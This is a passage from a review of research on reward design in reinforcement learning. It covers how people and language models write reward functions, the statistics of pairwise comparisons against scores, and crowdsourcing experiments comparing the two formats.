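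The test also relied on averages of ten runs, which can be far off. In the computational part, the researchers reran one reward function they had picked for its extreme results, and its average with one algorithm fell from about 232,000 to about 139,000 steps. But in some of the 15 cases, the difference is too large to dismiss. One participant dropped a reward function that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with that algorithm and submitted one that gave 1,031.

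### People with no training in AI

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, expected people without AI training to find rewards harder to specify than goals. They used three simple tasks, in which a robot carries a suitcase, a robot arm stacks blocks and a self-driving car picks up a passenger. Each participant watched a video of the desired behaviour, then specified it as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a grid with a number for doing each action while each fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

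The 15 participants got 47% of the rewards right and only 18% of the goals. Most of the mistakes with goals came from ticking conditions that were true during the task but not at the end. For example, if the robot picks up the suitcase and then puts it down somewhere else, "the robot is holding the suitcase" cannot be part of the final state.

Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, and five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another version, participants gave points for facts alone, without actions, and got 67% right in both formats. A separate group of 15 read a specification and picked the matching video out of three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

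Participants still much preferred goals, and in the main test 87% found them easier to specify. Rewards took an average of 149 seconds to specify, compared with 82 for goals, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. So a format can feel easier and take less time without being more accurate. The same could be true of comparisons, so evidence that people find them easy would not show whether people answer them well.

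In the main test, these novices got the same share of rewards right as the experts did on the Hungry Thirsty task, but the two tests differ in almost every way.

| | Booth and colleagues | Rani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 people with training in reinforcement learning | 15 people recruited online, mostly with no AI course behind them |
| Instructions | A written description of the goal | A video of the behaviour to reproduce |
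| Numbers to fill in | 4, plus an algorithm and its settings | Roughly 24 to 35 |
| Environment | Thirst strikes at random | Nothing happens at random |
| Standard for a correct reward | The best behaviour does as well as possible in all 12 layouts | The best behaviour matches the video |
| Correct | 47% | 47% in the main test, 67% in each follow-up |

Rani and colleagues point out that the agents in the three simple tasks couldn't get stuck in loops. This rules out the mistake most of the experts made, where the agent keeps collecting a small reward forever. The test was also lenient because it counted a reward as correct even if other behaviours were equally good under it, which happened in 9% of cases. Excluding those cases lowers the figure for the main test to 38%.

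The result still shows that many ordinary people can write or read rewards for a short task with a clear end. Problems seem to begin when rewards can add up over a long time, or when one reward function has to work in many situations.

### One environment at a time

A designer who wants a reward to work everywhere usually tunes it on several environments at once, and a change that repairs the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment instead. Software then combines them, using the model from inverse reward design that treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. If the designer writes r̃<sub>*i*</sub> for environment *M*<sub>*i*</sub>, the probability of each possible true reward *r*\* is

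$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r_1, \ldots, \tilde r_N) \propto P(r^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde r_i \mid r^*, M_i)$$

Suppose a robot's reward has one weight each for grass, gravel and mud. A reward written for a map with only grass and gravel is evidence about how those two compare, but not about the weight of mud. A second reward, written for a map with gravel and mud, provides that evidence. The robot then plans using the average of the rewards that fit all the evidence.

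Thirty people recruited online tried both ways of working in a grid world with five maps, using sliders to set the weights. A second study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and some fragile objects. Across the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51% less time, and participants rated it 85% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also did better in new environments, with the robot's regret (how far it fell short of the best possible result) 70% lower.

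The gains were smaller in follow-up experiments, where the method took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and did about as well as the usual method when every environment contained all of them. In the grid world, participants tried to reproduce a path that the researchers showed them, so the experiment tested whether they could find the right numbers, not whether they knew what they wanted.

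The Hungry Thirsty results fit this approach. At least 11 of the 30 experts wrote a reward that was right for the easy layout but wrong for the hard one. Their rewards were good evidence of what they wanted in some layouts but did not define it well overall. Ratner and colleagues also showed that writing rewards can be made much easier without switching to another kind of feedback. Papers that adopt comparisons because rewards are hard to write rarely discuss this alternative.

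### Checking a reward against a person's preferences

Comparisons can also help someone who is writing a reward by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares some courses of behaviour, and software ranks the same ones by their return under the reward function. The coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, measures how well the two agree:

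$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number that only the person considers equal.

In their example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The person's ranking matches the reward function's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

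The coefficient can be computed without a "true" reward to compare against, and potential-based additions don't affect it as long as the behaviours start from the same situations. But it gives every pair equal weight, so the single disagreement here, about a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips, lowers the coefficient only as much as a disagreement about two nearly identical safe trips would. A reward function with a coefficient of 1 may also still misrank behaviours that nobody ranked.

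Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes, with videos, and had to choose which of two reward functions matched it better. With only the reward functions to go on, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they chose the better one 93% of the time, and their workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

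This is the clearest evidence so far that reward numbers are hard to interpret, even for people who work with them. The novices who matched rewards to videos with 91% accuracy had a much easier job, with three options and a robot that could not loop. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, not from a person. People would give less consistent preferences, and giving them would take time.

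A second study was harder and more realistic. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time a person had made the comparisons, and participants watched 15 pairs of clips to learn her preferences. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

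Agents trained on the first group's final rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. Workload was about 30% lower in the first group. With so few people, the difference is only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test. The 20% had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible for five people only if about one of them wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. All five could have checked their weights against every pair of clips, but most still couldn't write a working reward by hand, even though the group averaged 50 adjustments. Even the group with the coefficient needed 44, which led Muslimani and colleagues to have software fit the rewards to the comparisons instead.

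### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, language models have taken over some of the work of writing reward functions. Eureka, a system by Ma, Liang and colleagues, gives a model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and has it write a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward function whose policy does the task best. It then shows the model how the values of that function's parts changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

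*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods using a language model to write reward functions match or beat expert-written rewards on standard tests of walking and handling objects. Like people, language models design rewards by trial and error, but they can run many more trials. In one Eureka run, where a robot arm had to press a button, all eight rewards in the batch ran without errors, but the best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst to one that never succeeded.

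Eureka also needs an automatic measure of success to choose between rewards, and this measure can be as incomplete as any handwritten reward. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target, but Eureka's reward made the humanoid throw the package. The success measure only records whether the package arrives, so it does not distinguish throwing from pushing.

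Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, splits the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, judge from video whether the robot carried out each step. On 12 tabletop tasks, both systems did much better than the human-written rewards. On four humanoid tasks, the two systems succeeded about equally often, but the Reward Design Agent followed the instructions more closely. Another model from the same company judged how closely the instructions were followed, so the test could miss mistakes that both models tend to overlook.

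By 2026 there were more than a dozen systems of this kind, each with its own set-up. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced the BIRD benchmark to compare them. BIRD describes each method as a list of settings for one shared loop, in which a model writes rewards, software trains and evaluates policies, and the model revises the rewards. It covers 14 published methods, and the researchers compared 6 of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. For all but one method, each search ran for five rounds of eight rewards and trained 40 policies. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

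The methods turned out to be surprisingly similar. One called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but no other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers also switched on 30 design choices in turn, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model;
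- using task success to decide which rewards were best;
- letting the model see its last four turns.

The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They included advice on reward engineering in the model's instructions, and several ideas of the researchers' own. Intuitions about what makes a good reward seem to be just as unreliable when people design the process that produces the reward.

The searches also didn't rediscover the rewards that people had written. Each task has a reference reward written by its designers, which BIRD hides from the model. The researchers measured how far the model's rewards were from this reference, on a scale where 0 means two rewards lead to the same best behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, most methods produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference and didn't get closer over five rounds. Rewards closer to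 the reference didn't lead to noticeably better policies either. A good reward need not resemble the one written by the task's designers, which is another reason to judge rewards by the behaviour they produce.

### When the benchmark is wrong, and when the viewer is

Two of BIRD's researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 policies they watched had earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and they judged all nine unnatural.

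The reference reward function for walking gives reward for staying upright and moving forward at about one metre per second. To check that the strange gaits weren't an accident of training, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained policies. Robotics experts had written these reference reward functions for public use, so the failure is as much one of human reward design as of the language models.

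The raters' completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well on some tasks and poorly on others.

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

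These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. On clips they both rated, they agreed fairly well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well about naturalness, at 0.54. The HumanoidBench figure is also low partly because almost every clip got a very poor rating, so there was little variation to correlate.

The two lowest correlations have opposite explanations. On HumanoidBench, the raters' scores averaged 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reference reward was 0.33. The raters were right, because the humanoid was visibly hopping backwards instead of walking properly. A person choosing between two clips would have noticed this problem, which the reference reward did not reflect.

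On Assistax, where a robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient, the raters' score was 0.45 and the benchmark's was 0.24. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. One scratching policy earned a high reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force isn't visible on video, so a person comparing two clips could easily prefer the one in which the robot hurts the patient.

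## Theory of what comparisons can and cannot reveal

When people judge the same pair of clips many times, their answers split more evenly the closer the clips are in value. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models turn these splits into numbers by making assumptions about where the disagreement comes from.

### Fitting values to counts

Thurstone's model supposes that the labeller perceives the difference *v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub> with a random error, and picks A if the result is above zero. The errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation *s*, so

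$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. A difference of one *s* gives an 84% preference. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a logistic curve in place of Φ.

Suppose labellers compare three clips of the table-clearing robot, 20 times for each pair.

| Pair | Result | Bradley–Terry fit | Thurstone fit |
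|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 15 of 20 (75%) | 70% | 70% |
| B and C | B wins 15 of 20 (75%) | 70% | 70% |
| A and C | A wins 16 of 20 (80%) | 85% | 85% |

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time, no set of reward values fits all three results exactly under the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, a 75% preference means a difference of 1.10 in reward, so the first two results put A 2.20 above C. With that difference, people should prefer A to C 90% of the time, not 80%.

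Maximum likelihood estimation resolves the conflict by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss used to train reward models. Values of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 for the three clips give a loss of 33.4. The lowest possible loss is 32.9, at 0.86, 0 and −0.86. With these values, each clip's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, A is predicted to win about 14 times against B and 17 times against C, which matches its total of 31. Thurstone's model with *s* = 1 gives 0.51, 0 and −0.51, which are on a different scale but lead to almost the same predictions.

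*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) points out that the loss is convex in both models, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Neural-network reward models lack this guarantee. Even in the two convex models, lopsided data can leave no finite value that fits best. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, for example, raising its value would always improve the fit. The usual remedy is to limit the values or penalise large ones.

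### The missing constant and the missing links

Because only differences in value affect the predictions, comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every value. Statisticians usually fix the constant by making the values sum to zero. The choice of constant doesn't affect the ranking of clips, but it can matter in reinforcement learning. If all clips have the same length, say 20 steps, adding 2 to the reward for each step adds 40 to every clip's value, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the added reward can make a robot stay away from its goal when it would otherwise have hurried there.

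A similar problem arises when some clips are never compared, even indirectly. Suppose labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 100 to the rewards of both A and B then leaves the predictions for both comparisons unchanged, so the data cannot show whether A is better than C. To avoid this, a chain of comparisons has to link all the clips.

The choice of pairs also affects how many comparisons are needed. For 20 clips of nearly equal value, comparing each clip only with the next one in a line takes about seven times as many comparisons as covering all pairs equally. Comparing every clip with one reference clip takes about twice as many. Shah and colleagues proved that the line design gets steadily worse as items are added, while the reference design stays within a constant factor of the best. They also conjectured a formula for the error under any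 choice of pairs. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later confirmed one direction of this conjecture by proving lower bounds on the error.

A reward model can also use shared features to apply what it learns from one pair, such as that falling glasses are bad, to clips that nobody compared. But its estimates remain poor where the data are thin, whether the data are comparisons or scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With more comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates such a reward more accurately on the kinds of pairs that labellers saw. A policy trained on the estimate can still do badly, because training steers the policy towards actions with the highest predicted reward, including those with hardly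 any data. For any number of comparisons, there are cases where the policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average. The paper's remedy is to lower the predicted reward of actions that few comparisons cover.

### One bit against a number

A score out of 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, but scores do not necessarily carry more information. The formal argument that they must uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information. Since anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, the comparison cannot contain more information than the scores. Shah and colleagues reply that this argument assumes people's direct comparisons are exactly as noisy as comparisons computed from their scores. The theorem does not apply if comparing is a different mental act with smaller errors.

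How much smaller the errors have to be can be worked out for two clips of nearly equal value. Let δ be the true difference between them. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. With enough data, the variance of a good estimate is one divided by the total information. For a yes-or-no answer with probability *P*, the information about δ is the squared slope of *P* divided by *P*(1 − *P*). At a tie, *P* is ½ and the slope of Thurstone's curve is 1/(*s*√(2π)), so one comparison gives

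$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{1/(2\pi s^2)}{1/4} = \frac{2}{\pi s^2}$$

Now suppose the labeller scores both clips instead, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation *c*. The difference between the scores has variance 2*c*², so the pair gives

$$I_{\text{scores}} = \frac{1}{2c^2}$$

The comparison is worth more if 2/(π*s*²) is greater than 1/(2*c*²), which means

$$s < \frac{2c}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,c$$

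If people compared by forming two inner scores and subtracting them, *s* would be √2 × *c*, or about 1.41*c*. A comparison would then carry 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the two scores. The case for comparing therefore depends on it being less noisy than scoring twice and subtracting, and a slight reduction in noise is not enough.

| Comparison noise *s* | Accuracy against comparisons computed from scores | Information against the two scores |
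|---|---|---|
| Below 1.13*c* | Higher | More |
| 1.13*c* to 1.41*c* | Higher | Less |
| Above 1.41*c* | Lower | Less |

In the middle row, an experimenter who converts scores into comparisons and counts errors would find direct comparisons more accurate, although the original scores were more informative. For example, if two clips differ by half of *c*, comparisons computed from scores pick the better one 64% of the time, but direct comparisons have to pick it about 68% of the time to be as informative as the scores. Direct comparisons were more accurate in most of Shah's crowd experiments, but this alone shows only that *s* is below 1.41*c*. Shah et al. inferred from it in their 2015 preprint that *s* is below *c*, then replaced this with the weaker, correct bound in the journal version.

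A comparison gives less information about the size of the difference between two clips as that difference grows, because the labeller gives the same answer more often. At a difference of one *s*, it gives 69% as much information as at a tie. At two *s* it gives 21%, and at three *s* it gives 2%. A pair of scores gives the same information whatever the difference, as long as the scores don't hit the end of the scale.

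The calculation can be extended to *d* clips of nearly equal value. If labellers give *n* answers in total, covering all clips or all pairs equally, the expected squared errors, added up over all the clips, are approximately

$$E_{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{\pi s^2}{4} \cdot \frac{(d-1)^2}{n} \qquad E_{\text{scores}} = c^2 \cdot \frac{d(d-1)}{n}$$

With many clips, the break-even value of *s* is again 1.13*c*, but now for one comparison against one score. If a comparison takes twice as long as a score, comparisons are the better use of a labeller's time only when *s* is below 0.80*c*.

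Shah and colleagues' main theorems also cover clips that are not close in value. They bound the minimax error, which is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. For both formats, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items and inversely with the number of answers, provided the pairs are well chosen. The size of a project therefore doesn't favor either format, and the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the values.

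Proposition 5 of the 2015 paper, which makes this comparison, gives an error that grows with *d* instead of *d*², and so does the Shah et al. journal version. This appears to be a mistake. Scoring each of *d* items *n*/*d* times gives each item's estimate a variance of *c*²*d*/*n*, and these add up to *c*²*d*²/*n*, which agrees with Shah et al.'s Theorem 2. An earlier version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), gives the error per item, for which *d*/*n* is correct. Both sides of Proposition 5 are missing the same factor of *d*, so its conclusion still holds.

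The theorems are much less informative about the break-even point. If all values are within one *s* of zero, the 2014 paper's upper and lower bounds for Thurstone's model differ by a factor of more than 500 million. The paper's practical advice is to collect a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, and measure the noise in each before choosing between them.

### Where strength of preference comes from

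If labellers never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only how they rank the options. Reward values of 3, 2 and 1 would predict the same choices as values of 100, 2 and 1.

A preference order is enough for some purposes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test: the data suffice if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result in the intended use. An order often fails this test when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot prefers a glass safely put away to one left on the table, and prefers either to a broken one. A reward of +1 for removing the glass and −5 for breaking it fits this order, and so does +1 with −50. The robot would accept a breakage risk of up to one in five under the first reward function, but only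 one in fifty under the second.

Longer clips can narrow down the penalty for breaking a glass, because the reward model adds up the rewards within a clip. If the owner prefers an idle robot to one that removes ten glasses and breaks one of them, the penalty must be above 10. This holds only if she also judges a clip by adding up its parts.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models estimate how strongly people prefer one option to another from how consistently they choose it. A preference expressed 95% of the time counts as much stronger than one expressed 60% of the time, and the curve each model assumes determines how much stronger. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 99.9% preference is 6.3 times as strong as a 75% preference, but in Thurstone's model it is only 4.6 times as strong. The two models are hard to tell apart on ordinary data, so the data may not settle which ratio is right.

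A more basic worry is that inconsistency may reflect how hard two clips are to tell apart rather than how much the difference matters. Labellers might agree 95% of the time that a plate looks better in the middle of the shelf than slightly off-centre, although none of them cares much. They might split 60 to 40 over which of two grips is less likely to break a glass, although they care a great deal about this. The Bradley–Terry model would infer a reward difference about seven times as large for the plates as for the grips.

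Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method avoids this problem by asking for choices between gambles. The owner chooses between leaving the glass where it is and letting the robot try to move it, with a stated chance of success. The experimenter varies the chance until the owner has no preference. If that happens at 98%, and a safely moved glass counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, then a glass left on the table is worth 0.98. Breaking it loses 49 times as much as moving it gains, which matches the reward function with the penalty of 50. Each answer is still a comparison, and the method works even for a labeller who never makes a mistake.

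However, the owner has to understand what a 2% risk means, and her choices have to satisfy the independence axiom, which someone with a strict limit on breakages may reject. A clip also shows only one outcome of a gamble, so to compare risks directly, a labeller would have to compare policies, using many clips of each or a summary of their results.

### When labellers differ

The models so far give each clip a single value, as if labellers agreed apart from random error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when choices also depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the labeller is or what instructions they had.

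Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value an answer that mentions the grant at 0 and one that leaves it out at 1. The other 20% value the answer with the grant at 10 and the one without it at 0. On average, the answer with the grant is worth 2 and the one without it is worth 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the grant, so the fitted model gives that answer the higher value.

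A better method of fitting the comparisons would not help. If low-income students valued the information at 1 instead of 10, leaving it out would be better on average, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always rank the options by their average value.

Fitting scores by least squares does recover the average, as long as users report their values on a common scale. That is a strong condition, because on a scale from 1 to 10, both groups might give their favourite answer a 10. Averages also give more weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous in other settings.

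The values that the Bradley–Terry model estimates from pooled comparisons are closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options. With unlimited data covering all pairs equally, both rank the options in the same order.

This can go against the majority. Suppose three of five labellers rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But A's Borda count is 60%, while B's is 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C. The fitted model therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of labellers will choose B over A, although 60% choose A. Without C, A would come first. A would also come first if its three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, so labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences.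 *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pipelines for training language models inherit these known weaknesses of the Borda count.

Hidden differences are harmless in some cases. If they shift the value of every option by independent random amounts with the same distribution, the fitted model ranks the options by their average value, under mild conditions. Thurstone's random errors are a special case. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the requirement of equal distributions because one option matters enormously to one group.

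Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in a public data set of chatbot responses. Labellers had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model had no information about which pairs were which. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
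|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a range of values and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy. The model learns a distribution of values for each response, which is wide when the two criteria conflict. Judging a response by the low end of its distribution penalises such conflict. This roughly halves the failures and slightly reduces helpfulness, though a model trained only on harmlessness fails far less often.

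Even one perfectly consistent person can have preferences that no set of reward values fits. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three.

| Clip | Position | Speed | Stability |
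|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a person consistently prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she judges each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three clips the same value and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although her answers never vary. Colaço Carr and colleagues drop the single reward and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Comparisons used this way can express some preferences that scores cannot.

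### The theoretical case for scores

People often use the same scale differently, so a common approach is to keep only the order of each person's scores and discard the numbers. Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that the numbers can help even if all we know about how each person uses the scale is that they give better items higher scores.

Their simplest case has two reviewers and two items. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. With only one score from each reviewer, there are no rankings to use, so any method based on ranks has to guess. Suppose the first reviewer is lenient and would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the second is strict and would give them 0.4 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better item has the higher score. If she gets the worse item, it scores 0.7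 and the better item scores only 0.4. Picking the item with the higher score therefore succeeds half the time, no better than guessing.

The gap is wider when the higher score is right, 0.8 compared with 0.3. Wang and Shah's method uses this by picking the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap *g*, for example

$$P(\text{pick the higher score}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

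The rule picks the right item 72% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, for an average of 55%. The same reasoning works for any two reviewers. If one reviewer always gives the higher score because her scale is much higher, the gap between the scores is wider when she has the better item, since her score is then higher and the other reviewer's is lower. If the scales overlap enough, the better item gets the higher score under both assignments. Wang and Shah also proved that no rule without randomness can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales.

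The theorem is a good argument against discarding scores that people have already given, but a weaker one for asking for scores in the first place. The advantage over guessing can be arbitrarily small, and the rank-based methods in this example fail only because neither reviewer saw both items. A single labeller who compared the two without error would always rank them correctly. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often easier and faster to give.

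In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether ratings or comparisons lead to better policies for one-step decisions, such as choosing a response to a prompt. In their model, a rater's bias can stretch or squeeze the scale but does not change the order of the average ratings. For example, a harsh rater might report the square of the true value, so 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, and if the noise stays the same, telling the two apart takes about 11 times as many ratings.

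When this kind of bias was extreme in the scores but absent from the comparisons, learning from comparisons had the better guarantee. When Ji and colleagues made bias and noise equally strong in both formats, comparisons had no provable advantage. They conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people make them with less bias and noise, which agrees with the break-even calculation. Their setting also favors scores, because each action has a fixed true reward. If results were uncertain, the harsh rater would value an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0.5 and a certain 0.6 at only 0.36, so a policy trained on her ratings would take the gamble despite its lower expected reward.

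*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary reference item, whose value the software estimates along with the others. Both kinds of answer then fit into one convex loss with a single best solution. Raising an item's rating can never lower its value relative to the reference, and when each answer lies within fixed limits, changing one answer can shift the results only by a limited amount. The reference also solves the problem of missing links, since every rated item is connected to it. However, all ratings share one reference, which suits a single labeller better than a crowd whose members use the scale differently.

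In simulations with 100 items, Fageot and colleagues allowed each method the same total labelling effort. A mixture of ratings and comparisons beat either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the software directed the comparisons to those items. Labellers can find the good items with little effort by rating them, but may give many of them the top mark. Comparisons can then separate these. The simulations used artificial data and assumed how much effort each kind of question takes, so the best mixture for human labellers depends on how long they take to answer and how noisy their answers are.

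## Experiments on whether people compare more accurately than they score

Shah and colleagues accompanied their theory with crowd experiments that measured both the time workers took and the noise in their answers. They posted seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid 20 cents per task. They randomly assigned each task's 100 workers to either score the items or compare them. In one task, scorers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while comparers saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

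To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score. A tie counted as half an error.

| Task | Items | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
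| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising lines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was quicker in all seven tasks and had less error in six. If the two formats were equally accurate, comparing would still have less error in six or more tasks about 6% of the time. Several of the differences in error are also small. With about 50 workers in each group, only the differences for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce.

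The last two tasks have no true answer, so "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Workers who compared advertising lines disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% that coin flips would give. Some of them may have liked different lines, which is not a mistake. These two tasks are the most like judging a robot's behaviour, and comparing had little or no advantage in them.

Both groups saw the same items, according to Shah and colleagues' 2014 version of the paper, which also gives the item counts, but they may not have answered the same number of questions. Scoring ten photographs takes ten questions, while pairing them off could take as few as five. With five, each comparison of ages would have taken about 6 seconds and each score 7, so most of the time saved would have come from asking fewer questions. The piano notes are better evidence that comparing is faster. The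 researchers' later analysis needed a chain of comparisons linking all ten notes, which takes at least nine comparisons. If every worker heard the same pairs, each comparison took at most 7 seconds, while each score took 13.

### Whether the comparisons carried more information

Comparisons are more informative than scores only if their noise is below about 1.13 times the noise in a score. Estimated roughly from the error rates, the ratio of comparison noise to score noise is between 0.5 and 0.9 for circles and between 0.8 and 0.9 for piano notes, depending on how the gaps between items vary. It is between 1.0 and 1.2 for ages, about 1.1 for spelling and about 1.2 for distances. Comparisons were therefore clearly more informative in only two of the five tasks with true answers.

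Shah and colleagues also tested the formats in three tasks without turning scores into comparisons. They drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated the items' values from each group's answers, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) and Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings (higher is better).

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring |
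|---|---|---|---|---|
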